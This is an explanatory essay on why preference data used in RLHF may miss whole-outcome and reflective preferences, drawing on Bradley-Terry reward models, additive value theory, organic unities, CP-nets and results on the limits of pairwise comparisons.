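# Whole-outcome and reflective preferences as limits on fixed preference training data

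## What preference data record and what they assume

Preference data are records of people's choices between outputs of an AI system. A person sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and a developer uses many thousands of these choices to train the system to produce more replies of the favoured kind. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was developed in research on simulated robots and video games and later spread to the large language models behind chatbots. It is still a common way to give a model qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tact or clarity.

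The method assumes that a choice is evidence of what a person values, which is usually true. But each choice is made once, between two replies in a single exchange, and a record of such choices may miss at least two features of human preference. A person can value a whole in a way that adding up the values of its parts doesn't reproduce, and can come to judge differently after thinking longer, learning more or living with the result. Mathematics and experiment can partly answer how far these features limit what a model can learn from recorded choices, but the answer also depends on a philosophical dispute about which of a person's judgements ought to count.

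### From a choice to a training signal

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers first train it to answer requests, using examples of instructions and good responses, and preference training usually follows. This training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input and a record of which one a person chose. In *Lecture 2* of his 2026 course on the subject, Nathan Lambert gives the example of a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The annotator picks a reply explaining that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones over a reply that mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

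A pile of such picks covers only the replies that somebody happened to compare, while training needs a verdict on every new reply the model produces. So developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. The scores have to predict the picks, and the link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two replies. Then

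P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the gap between two replies' scores matters, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. If the scores are equal, each reply has an even chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, people should choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% with a gap of 2 and about 95% with a gap of 3.

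Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the good explanation of the sky scores one point above the vague one, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores one point below, the penalty is about 1.31, and the program corrects the network more strongly.

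The language model then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average of r(x, y) − β × D

where x is a prompt, y the reply, D a measure of how far the model's replies have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β the price of drifting. Another route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to collect quality judgements, counts both as standard tools. The underlying picture of choice is the same in each: as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out, RLHF and DPO alike assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

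Much of what annotators express is lost before training. In one early interface for Anthropic's Claude models, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly for one reply to strongly for the other, and the developers then reduced the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta's Llama 2 team did use the strength of preference in training, by requiring a wider gap in score for strongly preferred replies, but the Llama 3 team removed this requirement after seeing diminishing gains from it. Lambert stresses in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen reply need only be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

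### The place of human choices in 2026

Human choices were once the main source of reward for language models, but other sources are now used too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two, verifiable rewards and rubrics. Verifiable rewards come from a mechanical check, such as running a program against its tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. They need a task with a definite right answer, and *RubricHub* (2026) cites that limitation as the reason for the turn to rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt. For a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, it might require exactly five items from different cultures and give credit for lively writing. A language model marks each criterion, and a program combines the marks into one score.

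Models also make many of the comparisons that people used to make. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model reads two replies and selects the one that better fits principles from a written list. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at between one and ten dollars or more, and that of a model's label at under a cent. But he also reports that leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive asset, and that human data tend to set the direction that synthetic data then scale up. The laboratories disclose little, so this is an informed observer's account, and the proportions of human and AI labels used to train the latest models are unknown. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training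 text, a phrase that would cover both kinds of label.

Human feedback may continue to decline in importance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take that possibility seriously in *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers express real preferences, but note that preference-based supervision is still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. The newer methods have the same difficulty, because people write the principles and the judging models learned what a good answer looks like from human text and labels. A rubric raises the problem of wholes and parts even within a single reply, because it scores features one at a time and then combines the scores.

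### What stays fixed when someone collects a label

The first fixed thing is the unit that people judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Their reward model gave a value to each moment, and the formula above applied to the sum of those values over the clip. They did not discount later moments, and they note in a footnote that this treats the viewer as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By using short clips instead, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. They also mentioned that the reward could depend on the entire sequence of observations, which would loosen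 the assumption that each moment can be valued separately.

For a chatbot, the unit of preference data is normally one reply, usually the last in a conversation. The reward model gives the whole reply a single score, so it can learn that a joke improves one answer and ruins another. But training maximises the average score over separate replies, and no term in that average represents the pattern the replies make together. For example, an annotator who likes a warm compliment in one conversation has not said whether they would like a system that gives everyone the same compliment.

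A label records a preference at one moment, but developers store it and train on it later, often more than once. They also buy new data, as the Llama 2 team did in 14 stages, mostly because the model has changed and pairs of its current replies are more useful for training it than pairs from an old model. Most datasets cannot be used to tell whether the annotators have changed too, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the reasons a single score fits preferences badly, and calls instability over time and context a problem for anyone who collects a label and then trains on it repeatedly.

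Finally, each label records a judgment made with a particular amount of time and information, in response to particular wording. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues got a task description of one or two sentences and averaged three to five seconds per answer. Annotators of language models may get many pages of instructions. Some interfaces allow ties and others force a choice, and Lambert describes the effect of such details on users as poorly studied. An annotator who compares two pieces of medical advice sees the advice but not the patient's outcome.

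Data of this sort, collected once under one set of conditions and reused as the target of training, are fixed preference data.

### Two ways the record could fall short

Preferences over whole outcomes may not reduce to preferences over their parts. Suppose someone is planning a week in Naples and, when asked about Monday alone, prefers a museum to the beach. She gives the same answer for every other day considered by itself. A planner who added up these answers would book seven museums. But she wanted a week with some of each all along, and by Thursday, after three museums, she would much rather swim. Her preference about Thursday is inseparable, meaning that it reverses when the rest of the week changes. She answered every question truthfully, but each was a local comparison, which left open what would happen on the other days.

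The other claim is that judgements may change under reflection. Suppose a man shows two friends a draft of his wedding speech. One calls it wonderful; the other says that it runs ten minutes too long and that he must cut the story about the bride's former boyfriend. That evening he prefers the first response, but the next morning, after reading the speech aloud and timing it, he prefers the second. A preference pair collected in the evening would correctly record what he preferred then. His view the next day is closer to a considered judgement, meaning one held after adequate information, time and reflection, but it takes further argument to show that a machine should learn the considered judgement instead.

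Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make versions of both points. They argue that reward functions that score each moment separately cannot express preferences about how things unfold over time, and that aligning a system with a person's "rewards" assumes the person's preferences are static and independent of context. They add that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. If so, a change of mind after reflection need not mean that the person misread a fixed inner quantity.

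Neither claim depends on disagreement between people. A dataset with the traveller in Naples as its only annotator would have the same gap. Much has been written about whose preferences a model should follow when annotators differ, but even a perfect answer would leave her preferences misread. Nor does either claim depend on random errors, such as slips of the finger or lapses of attention. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming a 10% chance that the viewer answers at random. Such errors average out with enough labels.

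The Bradley-Terry formula alone cannot distinguish these things. Suppose 73% of the labels on a pair favour reply A. Perhaps 27% of annotators firmly prefer B, perhaps every annotator leans towards A but wavers, or perhaps they choose A when hurried and B when they have had time to check the facts. Considered alone, the pair yields the same score gap of 1 in every case. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they argue that the same inconsistency can come from a non-attitude, where someone with no preference answers because the form requires it, or from a dependence on wording that no model should copy.

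### Where the standard model works

Defenders of current practice can treat the formula as a useful approximation, as Lambert does, without claiming that it is exactly true. They can argue that much of what annotators compare is easy to judge, as when one reply answers the request and the other misreads it, or one program runs and the other crashes. People recognise quality more readily than they produce it, and there is little reason to expect their verdicts on such pairs to change by next week or after an hour's thought. These preferences are also separable, meaning that they do not depend on the other parts of the whole. Annotators would prefer the clear sentence about the blue sky to the vague one whatever else the model wrote that day.

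Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticise the model, still hold that it is a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating, have views that persist, and work with an interface that does not distort them. They think that many RLHF tasks with clear differences in quality "plausibly satisfy these conditions", but they did not measure how many do, and they found a good deal of inconsistency in two annotation datasets. Early experiments also offer some support. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for Christiano and colleagues to train agents on most of the robot and game tasks they tried. About an hour taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise in two seconds.

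The defence is weaker for the labels that now most need people. Developers have less use for human opinions when a program can check the answer, and Lambert says the field turns to preferences when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems about an optimistic goldfish. In his lecture on synthetic data, he also reports research in which the best mixture sent most comparisons to AI judges and the hard ones to people. If laboratories do the same, which outsiders cannot confirm, the easy pairs, for which the approximation is safest, make up a shrinking share of what human annotators see.

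## When the value of a whole is a sum over its parts

The preference for the clear sentence about the blue sky is separable, a property decision theorists call preferential independence. A part of an outcome is preferentially independent of the rest if a person ranks the versions of that part in the same order whatever the rest is like, as long as the rest is the same in every option compared. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) borrows an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant only that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price. If he would prefer the round table at every height and price and in every wood, shape is preferentially independent of the other features.

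Additive value is a stronger property. Each part gets a number, and the value of the whole is the sum:

V(whole) = V₁(part 1) + V₂(part 2) + … + Vₙ(part n)

When value is additive, every part is preferentially independent, because whatever two options have in common adds the same amount to both and cancels out. So one reversal is enough to show that a person's values are not additive over those parts.

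### An answer with instructions and a warning

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clear a drain with a caustic cleaner. The reply may include instructions, a warning about burns, both, or neither. The best reply has both. A reply with neither, which just suggests calling a plumber, is decent. Including only one is worse, because a warning without instructions lectures the user and instructions without a warning are dangerous.

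| Reply | Value | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 7.5 |
| Neither | 6 | 3.5 |
| Warning only | 4 | 6.5 |
| Instructions only | 2 | 4.5 |

The last column shows the sum that fits the values with the smallest total squared error. Instructions add 6 points when the warning is there (10 against 4) and take away 4 when it isn't (2 against 6), so on average they add 1. The warning adds 8 points with instructions and takes away 2 without them, so on average it adds 3. The fitted value for a reply with neither is 3.5, and adding these averages to it gives the other three fitted values.

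Every fitted value is wrong by 2.5 points, but the ranking error matters more. "Neither" is actually the second-best reply, but it comes last in the fit. A system that followed the fitted values and could not give both instructions and a warning would warn people about burns when they would have preferred to hear about the plumber. A rubric with one mark for instructions and another for a warning would have the same fault.

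Sometimes a value seems not to be additive only because it is measured on the wrong scale. Suppose a reply's value is a positive score for accuracy multiplied by a positive score for clarity. Clarity then adds more value to an accurate reply than to an inaccurate one, so no sum of the two scores gives the right values. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers, so a sum of the log scores ranks replies correctly.

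No such repair exists for the drain. Let f be any rescaling that keeps larger values larger. For the rescaled values to be additive, instructions would have to make the same difference with the warning as without it:

f(10) − f(4) = f(2) − f(6)

The left side is positive and the right side is negative, whatever f is. A ranking of wholes can still be additive if the parts change the size of each other's contributions, but not if they reverse the sign of those contributions.

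### When independence is enough

Even if there are no reversals anywhere, it doesn't immediately follow that a sum exists. The economist Gerard Debreu settled the main case in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted 1983). His theorem shows that an additive value exists under three conditions. At least three parts must matter to the person. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change in an outcome never makes its ranking jump. The parts must also be mutually independent, which means that each group of parts, as well as each single part, is preferentially independent of the others. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, proves a somewhat more general version and adds that the values are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point.

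Three parts are needed because independence requires little when there are only two. For a job with a salary and a commute, independence means only that more pay is better whatever the commute, and a shorter commute is better whatever the pay. It puts no limit on how the person trades pay against commuting. With holidays as a third part, independence also requires that this trade be the same however many days off the job offers, and restrictions of this kind are enough to put all the parts on a common scale.

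With only two parts, a further condition is needed for value to be a sum. Wakker uses one named after the mathematician Thomsen. Let a, b and c be three salaries and s, t and u three commutes. Suppose that a with t is exactly as good as b with s, and that b with u is exactly as good as c with t. Then a with u must be exactly as good as c with s. This always holds when value is a sum, because adding a + t = b + s to b + u = c + t and cancelling b and t leaves a + u = c + s. Debreu built his proof on the condition's geometric meaning. On a graph of salary against commute, with curves drawn through equally good jobs, value is additive if one can stretch the two axes until all the curves become parallel straight lines.

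Debreu's theorem suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as a salary, so it is less helpful for checklists, where an item such as a warning is either present or absent. *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on All Components* points out that the standard theories rule out applications in which some of the variables are discrete. Necessary and sufficient conditions exist for finite sets of options, but Wakker describes them as an infinite sequence of axioms with no straightforward way to test them. It is therefore easy to show that a set of yes-or-no judgements is not additive when a reversal turns up, but harder to show that it is additive.

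### Averages and gambles

So far only the order of outcomes has mattered. But training maximises an average score, and a system whose replies vary is in effect a gamble over replies. The sizes of the gaps between values also matter for gambles, and taking logarithms changes them.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory for choices under risk in a 1976 book. Bacchus and Grove (2013) restate the main results in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, which first appeared in 1995. A set of parts is utility independent if the person's preferences among gambles on those parts don't depend on the level at which everything else is fixed. If every set of parts has this property, the utility of the whole is either a sum of functions of the single parts or a product of such functions plus a constant. If only each single part has it, the formula needs extra constants for the interactions,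 and there can be exponentially many of them.

A simple sum requires additive independence, which is much more demanding. The person must care only about the chances of each part separately, and not about which parts tend to occur together. Bacchus and Grove give an example in which being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. In the first gamble, all four outcomes are equally likely, and the expected utility is 2. In the second, the person has an even chance of getting both or neither, and the expected utility is 2.5. The chance of health is one half in each gamble, and so is the chance of wealth, yet this person prefers the second.

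The example also shows that taking logarithms can erase a preference between gambles. Adding 1 to each utility changes no preference between gambles and makes the four numbers 6, 3, 2 and 1. These numbers are products, in which health multiplies the value by 3 and wealth by 2. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums and keeps the four outcomes in the right order, but it gives the two gambles the same expected value, so the person's preference between them disappears. A rescaling that preserves the ranking of replies can therefore change the results of a method that averages their scores. The scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model can't be freely rescaled either, because the model's predictions depend on the gaps between scores.

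### Organic unities

Philosophers reached the same structure by asking what makes things good. In 1903 G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he called wholes whose value differs from that sum organic unities. Pleasure at another person's suffering is a standard case. Moore thought pleasure is always good in itself, so he had to explain why this pleasure makes things worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory*, he held that the pleasure and its object form a whole bad enough to outweigh the good of the pleasure.

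A case from Roderick Chisholm is closer to the week in Naples. It involves two beautiful paintings that are exactly alike and a beautiful piece of music, where contemplating one of the paintings is slightly better than listening to the music. It still seems better to have one painting and the music than to have both paintings. The painting is better than the music on its own but worse as an addition to the other painting, so the preference is inseparable and no rescaling would make it additive.

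Some well-known arguments in ethics ignore this possibility. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns him, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems worse than the other, and Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally, in euthanasia or anywhere else. *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) objects to such arguments. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) explains the objection as a charge that they covertly assume value is additive. If the difference between killing and letting die matters more or less depending on motive or consent, comparing two malicious men shows only how much it matters in cases like theirs.

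The same caution applies to preference pairs. Comparing two replies that both contain instructions can show that a warning is worth 8 points in such replies, but not that it does harm in a reply without instructions.

*Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka, 1998) distinguishes two ways to describe an organic unity. On Moore's view, the parts keep their values, and the whole has some additional value as a whole. For the drain, we start at 6, subtract 4 for the instructions and 2 for the warning, and add 10 because they occur together. On the other view, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, a part's value can depend on what accompanies it. The warning is then worth −2 throughout, while the instructions are worth −4 alone and 6 beside the warning. Both views give a total of 10. Hurka shows that the two views can always assign the same value to the whole, so a record of choices between wholes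 could not settle which is right.

Philosophers disagree about this. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, argues that even intrinsic value varies with context, because of the link between values and reasons. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, uses the same link to argue that parts keep their values. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, using pleasure at others' misfortune as its main test case. The dispute matters less for fitting a model to judgements than it does in ethics, because either description of the drain needs four numbers and an additive model has only three.

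### Describing the parts more richly

A defender of sums can reply that the parts were badly described. The traveller cares about the museums already visited, so the part should be described as "a museum after three other museums" rather than "a museum on Thursday". Perhaps any preference becomes additive once each part's description includes enough of its context.

Brown discusses an example that supports this reply. Graham Oddie took it from Kant, who held that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Suppose the virtuous and happy person has value 6, the virtuous and unhappy 4, the vicious and unhappy 2, and the vicious and happy 0. No sum over virtue and happiness gives that order. But Oddie replaces happiness with "just deserts", a part that is present when the person is as happy or unhappy as they deserve to be. Virtue then adds 4 and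 just deserts add 2, which gives all four values exactly.

The same method nearly works for the drain example. A reply is "matched" if it has both the instructions and the warning, or neither. The best additive fit over "warning" and "matched" gives 9.5 for both, 6.5 for neither, 4.5 for the warning only and 1.5 for the instructions only. The order is right, and each value is within half a point of the true one.

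But this only works if someone finds the right part. If we keep "instructions" instead of "warning" and pair it with "matched", the reversal remains, because instructions add 4 points to a matched reply and take 2 away from an unmatched one. And some preferences can't be expressed as a sum over any pair of yes-or-no parts. Oddie proved this for the case where only the combination has value and the other three outcomes are equally worthless, as with two halves of a banknote.

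Brown shows that the value of a whole can always be written as a sum over its parts if we allow more parts and less natural ones. His recipe takes the values of the wholes as given and solves a set of equations for the values of the parts. In the drain example, it produces four parts, each of which is the property of not being a particular reply. For instance, "is not the reply with instructions only" is worth 5⅓, and "is not the reply with both" is worth −2⅔. The reply with both has every part except "is not the reply with both", and the values of the other three (5⅓, 3⅓ and 1⅓) add up to its value of 10.

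So the reply is correct if it means only that some sum will match, but anyone who means only that has conceded nearly everything that was in dispute. Whether a warning is "matched" depends on what it is combined with, so a person who considers the warning by itself can't report it. Brown's recipe derives the values of the parts from the values of the wholes, so it doesn't help anyone who doesn't yet know the values of the wholes. Brown considers the complaint that this is cheating, and answers that he is defending only the claim that the totals agree and that he finds it very implausible that the parts explain the value of the whole.

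Brown also limits his conclusion that additivity is insignificant to parts that cannot exist on their own, such as a person's being either virtuous or unhappy. But one can cut a painting in half and hang the pieces separately. If the painting is good because of the contrast between its halves, neither half has that contrast on its own, and Brown thinks additivity is both significant and implausible in this case. A warning, a day in Naples and a single reply in a conversation seem more like pieces of a painting. People can consider each one alone, and preference data collection often asks them to.

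The other difficulty is the number of judgments needed. With n yes-or-no parts there are 2ⁿ wholes. A week in which each day is spent at either a museum or the beach has 128 versions, while an additive value needs only eight numbers (a starting value and one for each day). With 20 parts there are 1,048,576 wholes but only 21 numbers. A reward model can estimate the value of combinations nobody has judged, without storing a value for every whole, but only by relying on some regularity in how the parts combine. The question is then which regularity to assume.

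### Between a sum and a full list

One answer is to let parts interact in small groups and add up the groups. This is a generalised additive model. Suppose the reply about the drain may also contain a joke, which goes badly with a warning. Its value might then be

V = f(instructions, warning) + g(warning, joke)

The groups may overlap, as these do at the warning. Bacchus and Grove show exactly when a formula of this kind is right. In this example, the instructions and the joke must be additively independent of each other once the warning is fixed. They also prove that one can always draw a person's additive independences as a graph, with lines between parts that interact, and read the groups off the graph. If each of 20 parts interacts only with the next one, 19 tables of four numbers each replace separate values for the million wholes.

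*Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* describes additive models as often too restrictive, and generalised additive models as much more complex to elicit. One reason for the difficulty is that the tables overlap. If we add 5 points for the warning in the first table and subtract 5 for it in the second, every total stays the same. A single entry therefore has no meaning by itself, so we can't fill it in just by asking a person how good a warning with a joke is.

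Conditional preference networks (CP-nets) don't use numbers. For each part, the person names the other parts that affect their preference about it, then ranks the options for each case. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements rank all four dinners, from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white. One can find the best dinner quickly by choosing the soup first and then the wine preferred with it.

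The method works well when the dependence runs in one direction, as it does from soup to wine. With the drain it runs in both, because the instructions and the warning are each welcome only with the other. Boutilier and colleagues analyse a network with this structure and find that it is consistent but has two top outcomes, with no ranking between them. For the drain these are "both" and "neither". One can treat the two parts as a single part with four versions, but then the person has to rank all four, so the method saves no work for that pair. Boutilier and colleagues think such loops are uncommon. They found natural examples hard to construct, and one-directional networks worked well for them in laying out web pages and medical records.

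Where a loop occurs, questions that change one part at a time can't break the tie between the two best outcomes, so somebody has to compare "both" with "neither" directly. An annotator can make this comparison with an ordinary preference pair when the outcome is a single reply, because they see all of it, but not when the outcome is a week in Naples and they see only one day, or fairness between two users and they see only one conversation.

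## What comparisons of single cases cannot reveal

It can be impossible to work out how much an annotator cares about fairness between users from her answers about separate conversations, however many answers she gives. Flanigan and Si (2026) prove this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*.

A decision rule picks an output for every case it may face, such as which patient gets each kidney or which charity gets each delivery of food. Designers who want a rule to match someone's values usually show that person one case at a time and ask which of two outputs is better. These are local comparisons, but the person's views may be about the rule as a whole.

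### Priorities about a whole rule

In Flanigan and Si's model, a person has several priorities, and each one ranks complete rules. She may want to save as many people as possible, to protect her family, and to avoid harming one group more than another. Priority j gives a rule F the utility uⱼ(F) and has a weight ωⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The value of the rule is

U(F) = ω₁u₁(F) + ω₂u₂(F) + … + ωₘuₘ(F)

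Flanigan and Si don't claim that she would always endorse the rule with the highest total, because her priorities may conflict too much. They use the total to measure how much a learner loses by choosing the wrong rule.

A background rule fills the gap that a local comparison leaves: it fixes what the rule does in every other case. Suppose the question is whether the output in case x should be y or y′. For a background rule F, the gain from choosing y is

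Δ(F) = u(F with y in case x) − u(F with y′ in case x)

A priority is perfectly separable if this gain is the same number for every background rule. Saving the most people is perfectly separable, because sparing five people instead of two in one accident is worth the same whatever the rule does in other accidents. A priority is inseparable if the gain is positive for some background rules and negative for others. It is perfectly inseparable if the gain is some amount δ for half of the background rules and −δ for the other half.

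To answer the question, she has to reduce all these gains to one verdict for each priority. She might average them or go by the largest. Flanigan and Si allow either, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on which background rules produced which gain. She then weights the verdicts and adds up the evidence for y and the evidence for y′ separately. If there is little evidence on either side, she is indifferent, as when a trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If there is a lot on both sides, she is in conflict, as when it must hit either her mother or a thousand strangers. Otherwise she has a preference.

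The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and indecision is impossible. If each change to a rule brings the same gain whatever the rule does in other cases, we can turn any rule into any other by changing one case at a time and adding up the gains. Value is then additive over cases, so each output in each case can have its own score. If the person is also never indifferent or in conflict, her answer depends only on the difference between two scores plus some noise, which gives the Bradley-Terry model when the noise follows the usual formula. Conversely, any set of Bradley-Terry scores describes a person whose only priority is to maximize the sum of the scores.

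People do seem to experience indecision. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should get a kidney, and 18 showed some sign of it at least once, though even phrases such as "I guess" counted. For their results on inseparable priorities, Flanigan and Si assume that the person always picks an option.

### Two goods and two people

Flanigan and Si's main example has two goods, say two food parcels, and two possible recipients. One is a relative of the woman answering the questions, and the other is a stranger. There are four possible rules. The woman cares about equality, which they measure as twice the average benefit of whoever gets less, and about family, which they measure as the share of parcels that goes to the relative. Suppose equality has a weight of 0.9 and family has a weight of 0.1.

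| First parcel | Second parcel | Equality | Family | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Stranger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Stranger | Relative | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Relative | Relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Stranger | Stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ask her only about the first parcel, the effect of her choice on equality depends on who gets the second. If the second goes to the stranger, giving the first to the relative raises equality from 0 to 1. If the second goes to the relative, giving him the first lowers equality from 1 to 0. The gains are 1 and −1, each on half of the background rules, so equality is perfectly inseparable. If she averages the gains, equality gives no evidence either way. If she goes by the largest gain, equality gives equal evidence for giving the parcel to either person, which cancels out. The same happens with the second parcel.

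Family is perfectly separable. Giving a parcel to the relative adds 0.5 to the family score whoever gets the other parcel, so family decides both of her answers, and she leans towards the relative each time. A learner that assumes separable priorities infers that she cares only about family and gives him both parcels. That rule is worth 0.10 to her, while the best rule is worth 0.95. Only giving both parcels to the stranger would be worse. The learned rule loses 0.85 and the worst rule loses 0.95. A formula in the paper's main text implies a loss of 0.90 for the worst rule, but the full calculation in its appendix gives 0.95. The more she cares about equality, the closer the learned rule comes to the worst one. With a weight of 0.99 on equality, the learned rule is worth 0.01 out of a possible 0.995.

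More data can't help, because someone with quite different values would give the same answers. In the Bradley-Terry formula, we can multiply the difference in evidence by a number for how consistent a person is. The woman's difference is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and with a consistency of 20 she picks the relative 73% of the time. A man who cares only about family has a difference of 0.5, and with a consistency of 2 he also picks the relative 73% of the time. A million answers would let us estimate the 73% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which of the two people gave them. Flanigan and Si prove that the same is true for any weight on equality from 0 up to, but not including, 1. So a learner that allows for the possibility that she cares about equality still can't determine how much.

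Comparisons of single cases can hide other kinds of fairness too. In another of their examples, two applicants are alike except that they belong to different protected groups, and each competes with the same third person in a separate case. Equal treatment requires that both applicants win or both lose. This requirement favours nobody in either case alone, because the right answer depends entirely on the result of the other case.

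### Answers that fit and still mislead

A priority that does affect the answers can still mislead a learner. Suppose the person wants Ada to get 55% of the goods and Ben to get 45%. Flanigan and Si score a rule by squaring the difference between each recipient's actual and intended share, adding the squares, and negating the sum. With two goods, giving one to each scores −0.005, giving both to Ada scores −0.405, and giving both to Ben scores −0.605.

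A question about the first good alone leaves open who gets the second. If Ben gets the second, giving Ada the first raises the score by 0.6. If Ada gets the second, giving her the first as well lowers the score by 0.4. The average gain from choosing Ada is 0.1, so the person leans towards her. The same holds for the second good. A learner that scores each case separately can fit these answers perfectly with a simple preference for giving things to Ada. It then gives Ada both goods, although the person wanted nearly equal shares.

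The developer could not detect the problem from the data, because the fitted model predicts the answers exactly, including any the developer held back for testing. The closer the intended shares are to equal, the closer the learned rule comes to being the worst available.

The error here comes from the learner's assumption, because the answers do carry information about the priority. A learner given the information that she cares about shares could interpret the same answers correctly, which is one reason Flanigan and Si propose asking people for their priorities directly. With other mixtures of priorities, no separable model fits at all, and the answers can even form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A developer would probably attribute this to careless annotators. Flanigan and Si suggest that some of the inconsistency in preference data may come from this mismatch between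 the model and people's priorities, though they don't estimate how much.

### What the proofs assume

The cancellation in the parcel example depends on the woman treating all background rules alike, and real people may not. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the relative will get the other parcel. Giving him this one then changes equality by 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. After weighting, this outweighs her mild favouritism, so she picks the stranger. If she reasons the same way about the second parcel, the learner gives both to the stranger, which is the worst rule of all. If she instead gives the first parcel to the relative and keeps that in mind when answering the second question, her two answers describe one of the best rules. Dropping the assumption may make the result better or worse, depending on what she imagines. Flanigan and Si report no experiment on how people fill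 in the background, so nobody knows which of these respondents is typical.

One remedy is to state the background in the question. If the respondent knows that the relative already has the first parcel, she will give the second to the stranger. This gets harder as the number of cases grows, because each extra case with two possible outputs doubles the number of possible backgrounds. Often a summary would be enough, such as how many parcels each person has received, but the designer has to know which summary matters to the respondent.

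Exact cancellation also requires a symmetry that larger problems may lack. Flanigan and Si prove that, under mild conditions, equality is inseparable at every question when there are three or more recipients. They don't prove that the gains for and against cancel out, as they do with two parcels. Complete erasure may therefore be rare outside small examples, and misreadings like the one that gave Ada everything may be more common.

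The assumption that she always picks an option matters too. A form with a box for "I can't decide" could record that she is torn if she goes by the largest gain, because equality then gives her strong reasons on both sides. If she averages, equality gives her no reason on either side, so she has no conflict to report. Flanigan and Si simulated people who report indecision, but only with separable priorities, so their simulations don't settle the point.

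They argue that their results are relevant to language models, but they don't demonstrate it. A chatbot is a decision rule whose cases are prompts and whose outputs are replies. Their theorems concern what local comparisons can reveal, however large the system, so they consider the results relevant whenever developers use such comparisons as evidence of human values. This is right in principle, but it doesn't tell us how many of the preferences that annotators express about chatbots are inseparable.

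Unlike Flanigan and Si's rules, which always give the same output in the same case, a language model samples its replies. The penalty for drift in RLHF also stops training from turning every small preference into a choice the model always makes. A system that chose Ada 55% of the time would give her the intended share on average, but only by luck, because the frequency would depend on the size of the penalty and how noisy the answers were, as well as on the shares the person wanted.

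### Linked questions on a ballot

Voting theorists found related problems in referendums that ask several questions at once. Suppose a town of three voters votes on whether to build a pool, a library and a park. One voter wants the pool and the library, another the pool and the park, and the third the library and the park. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so the town builds all three, a combination that nobody voted for. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, show that with three propositions the winning combination can get the fewest votes of the eight possible combinations.

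That paradox comes from adding up the votes of people who disagree, and it can occur even if every voter's preferences are separable. The case of the two parcels is closer to the problem that *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* starts from, where a single voter's preferences on the propositions aren't independent.

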